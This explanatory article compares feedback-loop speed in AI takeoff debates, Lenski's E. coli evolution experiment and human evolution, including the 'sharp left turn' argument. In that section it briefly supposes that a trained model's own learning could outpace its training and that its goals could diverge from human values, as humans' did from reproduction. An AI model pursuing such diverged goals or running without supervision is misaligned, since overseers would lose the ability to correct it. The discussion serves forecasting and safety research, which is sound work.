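# Feedback loop speed in evolution, engineering and machine learning research

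## How to compare feedback loops

A feedback loop is a repeated sequence of making a change, testing it and using the result to choose the next change. Examples include a breeder mating the best animals in a herd, an engineer repairing a prototype after each crash, and a research team training an AI model, scoring it and training another. One pass can last minutes or decades, and people who study the future of artificial intelligence disagree about the effects of shorter passes. Quick feedback may make progress easier to steer, because errors show up while they are still small and easy to undo. But capability may also build up faster than anyone outside the loop can measure it, which would make progress harder to follow.

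### Takeoff and continuous progress

The disagreement concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, instead calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. That four-year timescale puts Christiano's "slow" within Bostrom's "moderate". World output now grows about 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years, while doubling it in four years would require growth of 19% a year.

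Progress can be continuous at any speed, as long as each step is small compared with the steps before it. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a review of researcher Tom Davidson's forecasting model, compares this to Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on its face is much higher than the point a millimetre away. In Davidson's model, about three years pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

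How fast a change appears also depends on what is measured. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* splits the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. Suppose the second part stays at 100 while the AI part starts tiny and grows steadily, quadrupling every year. World output first doubles within a year when the AI part goes from 50 to 200 and the total from 150 to 300. Before that year began, output had risen by only half. This world therefore fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, even though the technology never made a sudden jump.

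Nobody has watched a machine pass from human ability to far beyond it, so both camps argue from other processes that made things more capable. Evolution is one precedent because it is the only process known to have produced general intelligence. As *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* explains, the usual evidence for a jump is that humans went from ape-like ancestors to science and world dominance in a geologically short time. Engineering is the other precedent because people build AI on purpose, with budgets and test results, as they build ships and computers. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, uses the term "reference class tennis" for the way one side cites chess engines and the Industrial Revolution and the other responds with the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers. Because there are enough candidates to find an analogy for any answer, it makes sense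 to look at how each process worked before counting it for either side.

### Many small improvements, or feedback that builds on itself

Christiano made the case for gradual progress in the essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), long passages of which appear with replies in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He starts from the premise that an incredibly intelligent AI will have a slightly worse predecessor, which would itself transform the world almost as fast. If a developer can raise a sum to build a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for someone to raise half that sum for a system that would only transform it. By the same reasoning, he argues that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. If progress is gradual, people would see the change coming and could test systems slightly below human level while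 mistakes were still survivable. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had made the opposing case ten years earlier in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), using the example of a bond. If an investor spends the interest, total returns grow linearly, y = mt. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the returns compound, so dy/dt = my and wealth grows as e^(mt). An AI that rewrites its own algorithms is similarly reinvesting its gains, and Yudkowsky expected this process either to peter out quickly or to "go FOOM", his term for an explosive rise. Gradual growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely. He offered no numbers because he thought bottlenecks, windfalls and insights would make the real path too irregular to calculate.

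His physical example, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. Each splitting atom releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. If each fission causes on average even slightly less than one more, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's reactor each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more, a gain of 0.06% per cycle, and the reaction's intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. Doubling at that rate takes about 1,155 cycles, so each cycle lasted roughly a tenth of a second. The reaction grew because each fission caused more than one other on average, and it grew quickly despite the small gain because the cycles were so short.

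*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* identifies a weakness in the analogy between self-improving AI and a nuclear pile. A pile loses neutrons, but an AI does not obviously lose past improvements, so any system that can keep improving itself is already above the critical threshold. It then matters whether the next improvement is easier to find, because the system is now smarter, or harder, because the easy ones are gone. *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) takes a middle position, accepting that self-improvement is real but denying that it leads to a fast takeoff.

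Yudkowsky also has a reply to Christiano that does not depend on the pile, which is that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even a tenth of the effect. He points out in Yudkowsky and Christiano that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. This seems right about single inventions, but it applies less to the kind of industry Christiano's argument is about, where many well-funded teams each have a reason to sell the almost-good version.

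A feedback loop compounds when its output improves the process that produces it, so repetition alone does not show compounding. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky considers the claim that chip-making already improves itself because engineers use computers to design computers. He imagines restricting Intel's engineers to computers from 1998, or giving them sealed ones from 2018, and asks how much this would slow down or speed up development of the next generation of chips. If the speed would hardly change, the output does little to improve the process. Yudkowsky said he could not answer for Intel, but the same test can be applied to any loop.

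### The parts of a cycle

One pass through a feedback loop has five steps: proposing a change, building it, running it, measuring the result and deciding what to keep. Cycle time is the calendar time from one change to the next change that uses its result.

The slowest step in a feedback loop limits how much speeding up the other steps can help. Suppose a team needs one hour to propose a change to a program, four to build it, 24 to run it, two to measure the outcome and one to decide, for a total of 32 hours. Making the build instantaneous would shorten the cycle to 28 hours, so the team could complete 14% more cycles in the same time. Halving the run time would shorten the cycle to 20 hours and allow 60% more. Even if every step except the run took no time, the cycle would still last 24 hours.

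Yudkowsky gives a real example in his replies to Christiano. Designers can already design a vaccine in about a day, he writes, and the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would bring it to patients no sooner. He uses this against Christiano, as a reason why better AI might not show up in economic growth, but it also counts against the fastest versions of his own view. He once imagined minds running a million times as fast as a human brain, which would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, and asked whether they would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of computer chips. They surely would need less, but dividing 18 months by a million gives about 47 seconds, and no factory makes chips that fast. Fabrication would replace thinking as the slow step.

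A team with money to spare can run many trials at once, which adds information to each cycle without shortening it. Suppose random changes alter a design's quality by amounts that follow a bell curve centred on no change, and the team keeps the best of each batch. The best of ten trials will beat the average by about 1.5 standard deviations, the best of 100 by 2.5 and the best of 1,000 by 3.2, so each tenfold increase in trials adds less than the one before. If the team instead runs 100 trials as ten successive batches of ten, each starting from the winner of the last, and the spread stays the same, the total gain is about 15 standard deviations rather than 2.5, because the gains from each batch add up.

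Some work cannot be split up and done in parallel. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky notes that neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, while a processor of the time performed two billion steps a second. He suspects that the brain's parallelism mostly makes up for this slowness. A commenter on the post called that patently false, and it remains a guess. It is safer to say that a thousand scientists who talk to one another are not the same as one scientist who has read everything they have read.

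### The arithmetic of doubling

Progress per year is the gain per cycle times the number of cycles per year. The gain per cycle is an average that includes the failures. If nine changes in ten achieve nothing and the tenth adds 10%, the average gain is 1% per cycle.

When gains compound, multiplying the gain per cycle by the number of cycles underestimates the total gain. After n cycles with gain g, the starting level has grown by a factor of (1 + g)^n, so doubling takes ln 2 / ln(1 + g) cycles. For a gain of 1%, that is about 70 cycles, compared with 100 if each cycle added 1% of the original level. For a fixed gain per cycle, the doubling time depends only on the length of the cycle.

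| Cycle time | Cycles per year | Time to double at 1% per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 105,120 | about six hours |
| One day | 365 | ten weeks |
| Three months | 4 | over 17 years |

A slow loop can keep up with a fast one only by gaining far more on each pass. To match the daily loop, the three-month loop would have to reach about two and a half times its previous level every cycle. This may be possible, since a team with three months to prepare can change many things together and think harder about each.

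The table also shows how misleading the arithmetic can be. A five-minute loop completes 2,016 cycles in a week, and at 1% each the result would be about 500 million times better than the starting point. Hardly anything improves like that, partly because gains shrink. If the first gain is 1% and every later gain is 2% smaller than the one before it (0.98%, then 0.96%, and so on), the total improvement never reaches 65%, however long the loop runs, so the level never doubles. If every gain is instead 2% larger than the last, the first doubling takes 44 cycles, the second 23 and the third 16. These two series illustrate Yudkowsky's choice between petering out and exploding, but an observer would struggle to tell them apart over the first ten cycles.

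Noise in the scores would make the observer's task even harder. If a test's results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3%, a true gain of 1% is hard to detect. A team needs 72 runs of each of two versions for a difference of that size to be twice its standard error. Running all 144 trials in parallel saves time, but it doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing, because more runs only make that measurement more precise.

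Some steps in a feedback loop cannot be shortened. A side effect that appears after two years takes two years to find, even with a faster computer.

### Four questions to ask of any loop

**How long is the cycle?** Its length includes every step and all the waiting until the next change that uses the result. A comparison should also identify the slowest step, because that shows whether anyone could shorten the cycle.

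**How good is the score?** Most fast loops rely on a proxy score, a quick measurement that stands in for an outcome that is slow or expensive to measure. AI developers have long tracked how well language models predict a standard collection of text, and that measure improved smoothly through the early GPT models. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen's objection that the smooth curve didn't show at which value a model would become useful. Christiano answered that his prediction also covers outcomes people care about, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it, and he invited Yudkowsky to name a better measure. Gwern's objection still applies, because a loop can track its score perfectly without showing what the next change in the score will mean in practice.

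**How long does it take to recover from a failure?** A builder whose trials last a day each and succeed one time in ten needs 19 days on average to get a success if each failure takes a day to repair. If each failure takes six months of rebuilding, the average is about four and a half years. When a failure is irreversible, the loop stops, and its designers have to get the next step right by calculation instead of trial.

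**Who can see the result in time?** Calendar speed matters less here than speed relative to the observer lag, which is the time people take to measure a result and respond to it. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring takeoff by how much useful safety work people can complete while it lasts. By that measure, a takeoff of a few days could still be controlled if tools had made the workers fast enough. Fermi's team had only minutes. As the reaction grew, the neutron counter could no longer keep up, so the physicists switched to a chart recorder, whose scale they had to change repeatedly. They kept control because Fermi had calculated beforehand which layer would make the pile critical, and because he drew out the last control rod a little at a time, comparing the trace with his prediction before he moved it again.

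## Bacteria in the laboratory: thousands of generations in a few decades

Evolution is a feedback loop in which copying errors in DNA introduce changes, growth and competition test them, and the organisms that reproduce fastest supply most of the next generation. In most species this takes far too long to watch. Bacteria divide within hours, which is why Richard Lenski, an ecologist who had tired of trapping beetles in the woods, switched to studying them. According to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025), he wanted to know whether evolution would repeat itself from the same starting point. In 1988 he filled twelve flasks with *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, all from the same ancestral strain. His original goal was 2,000 generations, but the experiment is still running.

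### Twelve flasks and a freezer

Each day a researcher moves 0.1 millilitres of every culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh liquid, a dilution of 1 in 100. The liquid contains a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply until they have used it up. Growing back a hundredfold takes log₂ 100 doublings, so the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations a day. By the end of the day a flask holds about 500 million cells (Lenski, *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*), and 99% of them never reach the next flask. The researcher picks up cells at random. Selection happens during growth, because a type that grows faster makes up a larger share of the culture by the next transfer.

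Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the team freezes a sample of each population at −80 °C. The cells survive, so researchers can thaw them decades later and grow them alongside their descendants.

The latest published count is 82,500 generations. Barrick (2025), in *Return of the coli*, reports that the experiment restarted at 82,000 generations on 10 September 2025, when it returned to Michigan after three years in Texas, and that a colleague froze the 82,500-generation samples in late November. At 6.6 generations a day, reaching 82,500 takes 34 years of daily transfers. Moves between laboratories and the pandemic interrupted the work. For humans, 82,500 generations of 25 years each would take about two million years.

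The freezer also lets the researchers recover from mistakes. If stray bacteria get into a flask, the researchers can restart from an earlier sample. According to Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations*, past contamination had left one population 2,500 generations behind the official count and another 500 behind when the experiment passed 80,000 generations. The larger setback was a little over a year of transfers, a long delay but far better than losing the population.

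### How much fitter the bacteria became

Fitness in this experiment means how fast a population grows compared with a rival in the same flask. To measure it, researchers thaw the two competitors, let each adjust to the liquid separately, and mix equal volumes. They spread a little of the mixture on a plate of nutrient jelly and count the colonies of each competitor. A harmless genetic marker makes one competitor's colonies red and the other's white. They count again after the mixture has grown. The logarithm of the factor by which each competitor multiplied gives its growth rate, and fitness is one rate divided by the other.

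Suppose the ancestor multiplies 50-fold in one day and its descendants multiply 150-fold. The descendants' fitness is then ln 150 / ln 50, or 1.28. A 28% higher growth rate therefore triples their numbers relative to the ancestor's in a day.

*Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* reanalyses data from the early tests, in which evolved bacteria competed against their ancestor for one day. Fitness became harder to measure this way as the bacteria improved. At a fitness of 1.72, the descendants would outnumber the ancestor about nine to one by the end of the day, leaving few ancestral colonies to count. In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) therefore used a stronger competitor, a strain from generation 40,000, and ran each competition for three days. They needed more than 1,100 competitions to measure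 the small gains that remained.

Their purpose was to test a formula that an earlier study had fitted to the first 50,000 generations. If w is average fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations, then

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

The fitness values below come from this formula, and the last column gives the improvement it predicts over one more year of daily transfers.

| Generation | Years of transfers | Fitness relative to ancestor | Gain over the next year |
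|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 1.26 | 7.3% |
| 20,000 | 8.2 | 1.55 | 1.1% |
| 50,000 | 20.6 | 1.70 | 0.45% |
| 60,000 | 24.7 | 1.72 | 0.38% |

The bacteria improved almost as much in their first ten months as in the next seven years. Late in the experiment, doubling the number of generations multiplies fitness by 2^0.0950, a gain of 6.8%. Going from 60,000 to 120,000 generations would take another 25 years and raise fitness from 1.72 to 1.84 times the ancestor's. By the formula, fitness would reach twice the ancestor's at about generation 286,000, some 118 years after the start. Manufacturing costs often follow a similar rule, falling by a fixed percentage each time the number of units made doubles.

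Because the curve flattens so much, the researchers compared it with a formula in which fitness approaches a ceiling, at 1.70 times the ancestor's. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the formula with a ceiling predicted a gain of 1.3% and the power law predicted 3.9%. Lenski and colleagues measured 5.1%, which was closer to the power law's prediction but above both. All nine populations they tested improved in both halves of the period. The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *What We’ve Learned about Evolution from the LTEE* adds that fitting the power law to only the first 20,000 generations gives an accurate forecast of fitness up to generation 50,000.

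Even extended over millions of generations, the formula predicts growth rates that some other bacteria already reach under ideal conditions. It has not yet reached an obvious physical limit, though this does not prove that fitness can rise forever.

### Steps in one flask, a smooth average over twelve

Average fitness in a single population rises in steps rather than by the same small amount each day. Suppose a mutation makes one cell grow 10% faster than its neighbours, and that cell is among the five million that a researcher transfers. If its descendants survive the first few dilutions, their number relative to the rest grows by a factor of about 1.6 a day. They remain below 1% of the population for over three weeks, so average fitness barely changes. They then go from 1% to 99% in about 20 days, and average fitness rises by 10%. Biologists call this a selective sweep.

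Lenski reports that each population went through an average of about 3.7 sweeps in its first 2,000 generations, or roughly one every 80 days, with an average gain of about 6% per sweep. A new generation of cells appeared every three and a half hours, but establishing one improvement took nearly three months. The three-month figure is closer to what engineers would call a cycle time, although the next useful mutation can arise before the last one has finished spreading.

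Because routine checks are 75 days apart, a sweep can also be half complete before anyone notices it. In 2024 Alexa Morton, who ran the daily transfers in Barrick's laboratory in Texas, found red colonies in a population that should have produced only white ones. They made up about half the colonies at generation 80,500 and all 54 at generation 80,767, forty days later. Morton suspected contamination, but the red and white bacteria shared nearly all their mutations, so both belonged to the original population. The colour change gives no advantage in the flask and had presumably spread along with a mutation that does. When Morton later checked photographs from generation 80,000, she saw one red colony among a hundred or so white ones.

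The average over twelve populations looks smooth because their steps come at different times, and a 10% jump in one flask raises the average by less than 1%. The steps also become harder to see within each flask. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* attributes the early steps to mutations with large effects. Two processes then slowed progress. Useful mutations add less to a bacterium that is already fit, which biologists call diminishing-returns epistasis. Different useful mutations also arise in separate cells at the same time and compete, so many die out before they can spread. A mathematical model that includes both processes produces a power law like the one in the data.

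The experiment also shows roughly how much extra trials help. Three of the nine populations in the late tests had acquired defects that raised their mutation rates about a hundredfold. All three were fitter than any of the other six, so a larger supply of mutations did help. But any two of the nine populations typically differed in fitness by only a few per cent. The advantage was small partly because most of the extra mutations were useless or harmful.

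### The flask that learned nothing new for 31,500 generations, then did

Besides glucose, the flasks contain citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron. Citrate could also be food, but *E. coli* normally cannot grow on it when oxygen is present. The flasks hold about twelve citrate molecules for every glucose molecule. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, trace this surplus to a 1950 recipe that included citrate for a different kind of experiment. Later laboratories kept using the recipe.

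By generation 31,500, a few cells in one flask could use citrate, but only weakly. By generation 33,000, descendants that used it better dominated the flask, and its population had grown several-fold, making the liquid visibly cloudier. None of the other eleven populations has gained the ability.

The long wait had two possible explanations. The change might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations might have allowed a later one to have an effect it would not have had in the ancestor. To test this, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, restarted evolution from frozen samples of bacteria taken at different points in the flask's history. If the first explanation were right, early and late bacteria should have been equally likely to gain the ability again.

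Strains from later generations were more likely to evolve citrate use. In the replays, 13 of the 270 starting strains produced a total of 17 new citrate users, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. The ancestor never produced one. Blount, Barrick and colleagues then sequenced bacteria from across the flask's history (*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, 2012) and found three family lines that had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations. In the line that eventually gave rise to citrate users, 8 of 37 strains gained the ability in the replays, compared with 4 of 152 in the other two lines combined. This suggests at least two preparatory changes, one that all three lines inherited and another in the successful line.

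The genomes also revealed the decisive mutation. *E. coli* already had a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, but it was switched off when oxygen was present. A copying error duplicated 2,933 letters of DNA and placed one copy of the gene beside a switch that works in oxygen. At first, this barely helped. When Blount and colleagues built a single copy of the new arrangement into a prepared strain, the cells took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to begin growing on citrate, longer than the 24 hours between transfers. Further copies of the arrangement made growth on citrate much stronger. The ability therefore evolved through a long preparation, a weak first version and a period of refinement, although it appeared sudden from outside the flask.

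Leon and colleagues revised the first part of this story by adding the decisive mutation to the ancestor. It gave a fitness advantage of about 1%, close to the smallest difference their test could detect, compared with 2.2% in the first citrate user. The mutation might therefore have been slightly useful even early on, when it had to compete with glucose mutations that offered far larger advantages. The descendants of a cell with a 1% advantage would take nearly a year to reach half the population, ten times as long as those of a cell with a 10% advantage, and a better competitor would almost certainly replace them first.

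Mutations that brought quick gains on glucose also blocked the evolution of growth on citrate for a time. Adding the citrate mutation reduced fitness in 11 of 23 strains from the flask's later history, by more than 20% in five of them. Later mutations removed the penalty. In *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation in the Lenski evolution experiment*, Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues link part of the preparation for growth on citrate to a gene for an enzyme that makes citrate inside the cell. That gene mutated both before and after the bacteria evolved the ability to grow on citrate. By the time they did, improvement on glucose had slowed enough for the first bacteria that grew weakly on citrate to survive until better versions appeared.

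Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question how much one success in twelve flasks can show about how hard the change is to evolve. Other experiments have also produced citrate-using *E. coli* with equivalent mutations. These results weaken any claim that the ability is nearly impossible to evolve, and they fit well with Leon and colleagues' explanation that competition under the conditions of the flask did much to block it.

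The frozen samples have not explained one extinction. Bacteria that could not use citrate survived as a minority alongside those that could for more than 10,000 generations, then died out. Lenski's team restarted 20 populations from each of two earlier dates, and the extinction did not recur in any of them. Lenski suspects an accident, such as impure water or soap left in a flask, which would leave no trace in the frozen cells.

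### Does fast change last?

Selection in Lenski's flasks favours the same traits every day, so improvements can accumulate. Conditions in nature change, so a species that grows larger in one decade may shrink in the next. Evolution therefore looks faster when biologists measure it over shorter periods, a pattern that the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich examined in 1983.

One unit for these rates is the darwin, a change of 1 in the natural logarithm of a trait per million years. If an animal's body length increases by 10% in ten years, the rate is about 9,500 darwins. If the total increase after a million years is still only 10%, the rate is about 0.1 darwins. A high short-term rate is therefore a poor guide to how much a species will eventually change.

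*The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts* (Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues, 2011) used over 8,000 measurements of body size in mammals, birds, lizards and snakes to look for when changes begin to add up. The data came from historical studies, fossils and comparisons between living species. Over periods shorter than a million years, change was often fast but stayed within limits and did not accumulate. Over periods of one million to 360 million years, species grew steadily further apart. The best-fitting model combined small fluctuations with rare, large bursts. Uyeda and colleagues suggest that the fluctuations follow local conditions, while the bursts mark permanent moves to a different way of life.

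Part of the pattern, however, comes from arithmetic. A rate is an amount of change divided by time, so plotting rates against time puts time on both axes. If the amount of change has no relation to the length of the period, the rate still falls tenfold when the period is ten times longer. On logarithmic scales this gives a slope of −1, as Gingerich recognised. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, show that even random drift at a constant rate produces a slope of −1/2 when researchers compare separate lineages. In six published datasets, they found that differences in time alone explained over 99% of the variation in the relationship between rate and time.

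They recommend plotting the amount of change against time instead. This objection weakens comparisons of rates more than it weakens Uyeda and colleagues' main finding, which is about how much body size changes. When De Lisle and Svensson plotted the amounts of body-size change, they still found a statistically significant break in the trend, but no strong support for a broader theory that evolution has three separate modes on short, medium and long timescales.

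Lenski's bacteria show another reason short-term rates can mislead. According to the fitted formula, the average gain per generation over the first 2,000 generations was about 13 times the average over the first 60,000. The gains lasted, but each new one was smaller. Someone with the fitness data from the first 20,000 generations could have forecast average fitness at generation 50,000 quite accurately, but could not have predicted the citrate users from the same curve. The researchers later had to leave that population out of the average because their standard fitness test no longer worked on it. They could explain the jump only because they had saved earlier samples without knowing it was coming.

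## Human evolution: a slow loop that produced a faster one

Lenski's bacteria kept an improvement only if their descendants inherited it. An animal with a brain can also improve during its own life by trying things and remembering what worked, so two feedback loops run at once. The outer loop is a slow search that shapes a learner, in this case evolution, which changes the genes once per generation. The inner loop is the faster learning the learner does itself. The rapid rise from apes to science, the usual precedent for a sudden takeoff, came largely from this inner loop.

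### How long each loop takes

Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023), in *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years*, used DNA to estimate an average human generation length of 26.9 years, with 30.7 for fathers and 23.2 for mothers. Older and younger parents pass on different mixtures of new mutations, so the mixture from a given period is a clue to parents' ages at the time. *Limited role of generation time changes* (2023) tested this reasoning and found that generation length explains little of how the mixture changed, which makes the method less reliable for tracking how generation length rose and fell. The average is more reliable because it is consistent with an earlier direct estimate of 26 to 30 years, cited in *Estimating the human mutation rate from autozygous segments reveals population differences*.

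Generation length also differed between populations. When modern humans interbred with Neanderthals, their children inherited long stretches of Neanderthal DNA, and the reshuffling of chromosomes in each later generation made these stretches shorter. Shorter stretches today therefore mean that more generations have passed. *Different historical generation intervals in human populations inferred from Neanderthal fragment lengths* (2021) used the lengths of these stretches to find large differences in generation length between Eurasian and American groups. These differences apparently lasted for tens of thousands of years.

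Dividing the usual dates for human prehistory by 26.9 years gives a rough count of generations.

| Event | Years ago | Generations ago |
|---|---|---|
| Split from chimpanzees | 6–7 million | 220,000–260,000 |
| Early stone tools | 2.5 million | 93,000 |
| First *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 11,000 |
| Farming | 12,000 | 450 |
| Writing | 5,300 | 200 |

The oldest figures are the least certain. *Mutation rates and the evolution of germline structure* (2016) considers the possibility that generation time almost doubled as apes evolved larger bodies. If generations had been half as long ever since the split, the number of generations since then would be close to half a million instead of 240,000. The bacteria in Lenski's flasks would need about a century of daily transfers to reach even the lower figure.

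Learning is much faster than evolution. A child who touches a hot stove learns from it in about a second, a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, and a surgeon trains for years, which is still less than a generation.

### From human history to AI training

Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in 2022 and called the jump he expected a "sharp left turn". Steven Byrnes (2025) quotes it at length in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, and over millions of years this produced a brain that could learn. The brain was useful for finding food and living in groups, but it turned out later that it could also do physics. Soares points out that humans reached the Moon without many generations of natural selection for better rocket engineers.

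Evolution, the outer loop, produced an inner loop that made progress far faster than evolution could. Human genes changed little over the last 100,000 years, or about 3,700 generations, so nearly all the progress in that time came from the inner loop.

Training an AI model also involves an outer loop. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly runs the model on a batch of examples, measures its errors, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce them. If this happens to produce a model that can reason and learn for itself, the model's own learning might become faster than its training, as human learning became faster than evolution. Soares also expects the model's goals not to keep pace with its abilities, just as humans who understood reproduction still invented condoms to prevent it, although evolution had selected them for reproducing. The argument about speed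 doesn't depend on this argument about goals.

### Pope's reply: learning that died with the learner

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) accepts that human abilities jumped, but attributes the jump to a cause he thinks AI training lacks. When an animal dies, nearly everything it has learned is lost, and its young start with little more than their genes. Humans reduced this loss by passing on some of what they knew.

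Pope estimates the effect with numbers he considers conservative. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. If only one in 10,000 of those updates enters lasting culture, about 120,000 remain, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes.

This estimate counts only one brain and treats a single update in that brain as equal to a round of selection across a whole population, so the exact figure means little. But it does show how much depends on the share of learning that survives from one generation to the next. If only one part in a billion survived, culture would add about as much per generation as evolution does, even with the same brain. In Pope's account, people had always learned at this rate, and the jump came when they stopped losing nearly all of what they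 learned.

Pope argues that AI developers have no such lost learning to recover, because they choose the ratio of inner to outer steps and keep the result of their largest training run. They put most of their computing power into that run rather than into millions of small runs in search of a better design. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much computation as the final run.

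Developers waste some computation when they train each new model from scratch, but relatively little if each model uses far more than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest. Recovering all of that would be a small gain compared with a factor of 100,000.

For the human jump to repeat through the same mechanism, Pope writes, a developer would have to:

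- deliberately create an inner learner whose training signal makes no mention of human values;
- give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer loop;
- let it run without supervision.

The missing factor of about a billion is in the second condition. Experiments with nested loops have fallen far short of that factor. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method for teaching models to pick up new tasks quickly, used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop, and later researchers got about the same results after removing almost all of that loop. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, through AI systems either doing AI research or collecting their own new training data. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to test in advance.

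Evolution may waste less of what animals learn than Pope's account suggests. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026) describes a simulation of evolution with small neural networks. Each network trained on a task, and its score after training affected its chances of having offspring. The offspring inherited the parent's connections from before training, with random changes. One task was to learn which attributes belong to which plants and animals. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at this before training, but they learned it in 148 passes through the data instead of 1,597.

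Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Individuals don't inherit what their parents learned, but selection favours genes that make learning quicker. The journal's assessment describes the evidence as incomplete. If the result holds, evolution took 4,000 generations to make learning about 11 times faster, and every new network still had to learn the task from the beginning, so most of Pope's point still holds. The simulation also shows how a test can miss progress, because scoring the networks only before training would have shown none.

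### How sure is the explanation?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected that Pope was asking for too exact a repeat of the human jump. He argued that an inner learner needs to be better at the tasks that matter, and saw no reason this should take billions of times more optimization power. Pope replied that he had listed the conditions for a jump with the same cause as the human one, and that other causes were possible. Mowshowitz's objection still matters for forecasting, because a sudden hundredfold gain would be a shock even though it is ten million times smaller than Pope's factor. If an ability doubles every year, such a gain equals almost seven years of progress.

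Mowshowitz also argues that if civilization had developed through steady gains over millions of years, people would count this as evidence against a sudden jump in AI, so the jump that did happen must count at least slightly in favour of one. Pope answers that an observation supports a hypothesis only if it would have been less likely had the hypothesis been false. He thinks the human jump was almost certain once culture could preserve learning, whether or not learning systems in general tend to make such jumps.

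How much the human case supports a general tendency to jump depends on how confident someone is in Pope's explanation. Someone might start by giving such a tendency a 20% chance, and think that without it the human jump was certain if Pope is right about culture and impossible if he is wrong. If this person is fully confident in Pope's explanation, the human case leaves the estimate at 20%. At 80% confidence it raises the estimate to 24%, and at 50% confidence to 33%.

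Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, gives reasons to be less confident. Animals were passing on more than genes long before humans existed. Parents teach their young, the young imitate them, and beavers leave dams behind. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey moves its hand and when it watches another monkey do the same, which would help it imitate. If animals could already pass on so much, it is strange that they had not evolved to gain much more from it.

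Kulveit suggests that culture started a second evolutionary search, in which ideas spread from brain to brain and compete. Like the reaction in Fermi's pile, this search would take off once each idea led to more than one copy on average. A specific discovery, rather than a greater capacity to pass ideas on, could then have caused the jump. He imagines a world where repeating the right 128 bits casts a spell that raises fitness by 50%. In that world, a species could have ample capacity to copy and still gain nothing until it found the right string.

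One commenter answered that without symbolic language, none of the older channels could carry much general knowledge, which would restore Pope's bottleneck. Kulveit replied that language is the kind of innovation that can appear suddenly. Nobody knows enough about early culture to decide between these accounts, so the human jump is only weak evidence for a jump in AI.

### Learning without new data

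Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to settle the details. But he thinks Pope concentrates on how people pass on ideas and neglects how they select good ones and keep building on them. He gives the example of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data.

AI systems can already do something similar where software can check the results. A chess program can learn by playing against itself because the rules determine who won, and a proof assistant can check every step of a formal proof. Law, military strategy and business have no such check, so people rely on their judgement of which ideas make sense, which improves with practice. Byrnes expects that future AI systems will develop this judgement in every field and could then go far beyond what people know.

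Pope answers that a system can train on its own output only while it can tell its good work from its bad. In most fields, he expects the scores it gives its own work to drift away from real quality until it stops improving. Byrnes places more weight on judgement, partly because some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same number of measurements.

Better judgement would not shorten the experiments. In the discussion under Pope's post, a commenter imagined an AI experiment that takes three weeks to run. A person needs a week to choose an experiment and has a 50% chance of success, while an AI system needs an hour and has a 75% chance. The AI chooses 168 times as fast, but it averages one success every 28 days, compared with 56 for the person, so it is only twice as productive unless it can run many experiments at once.

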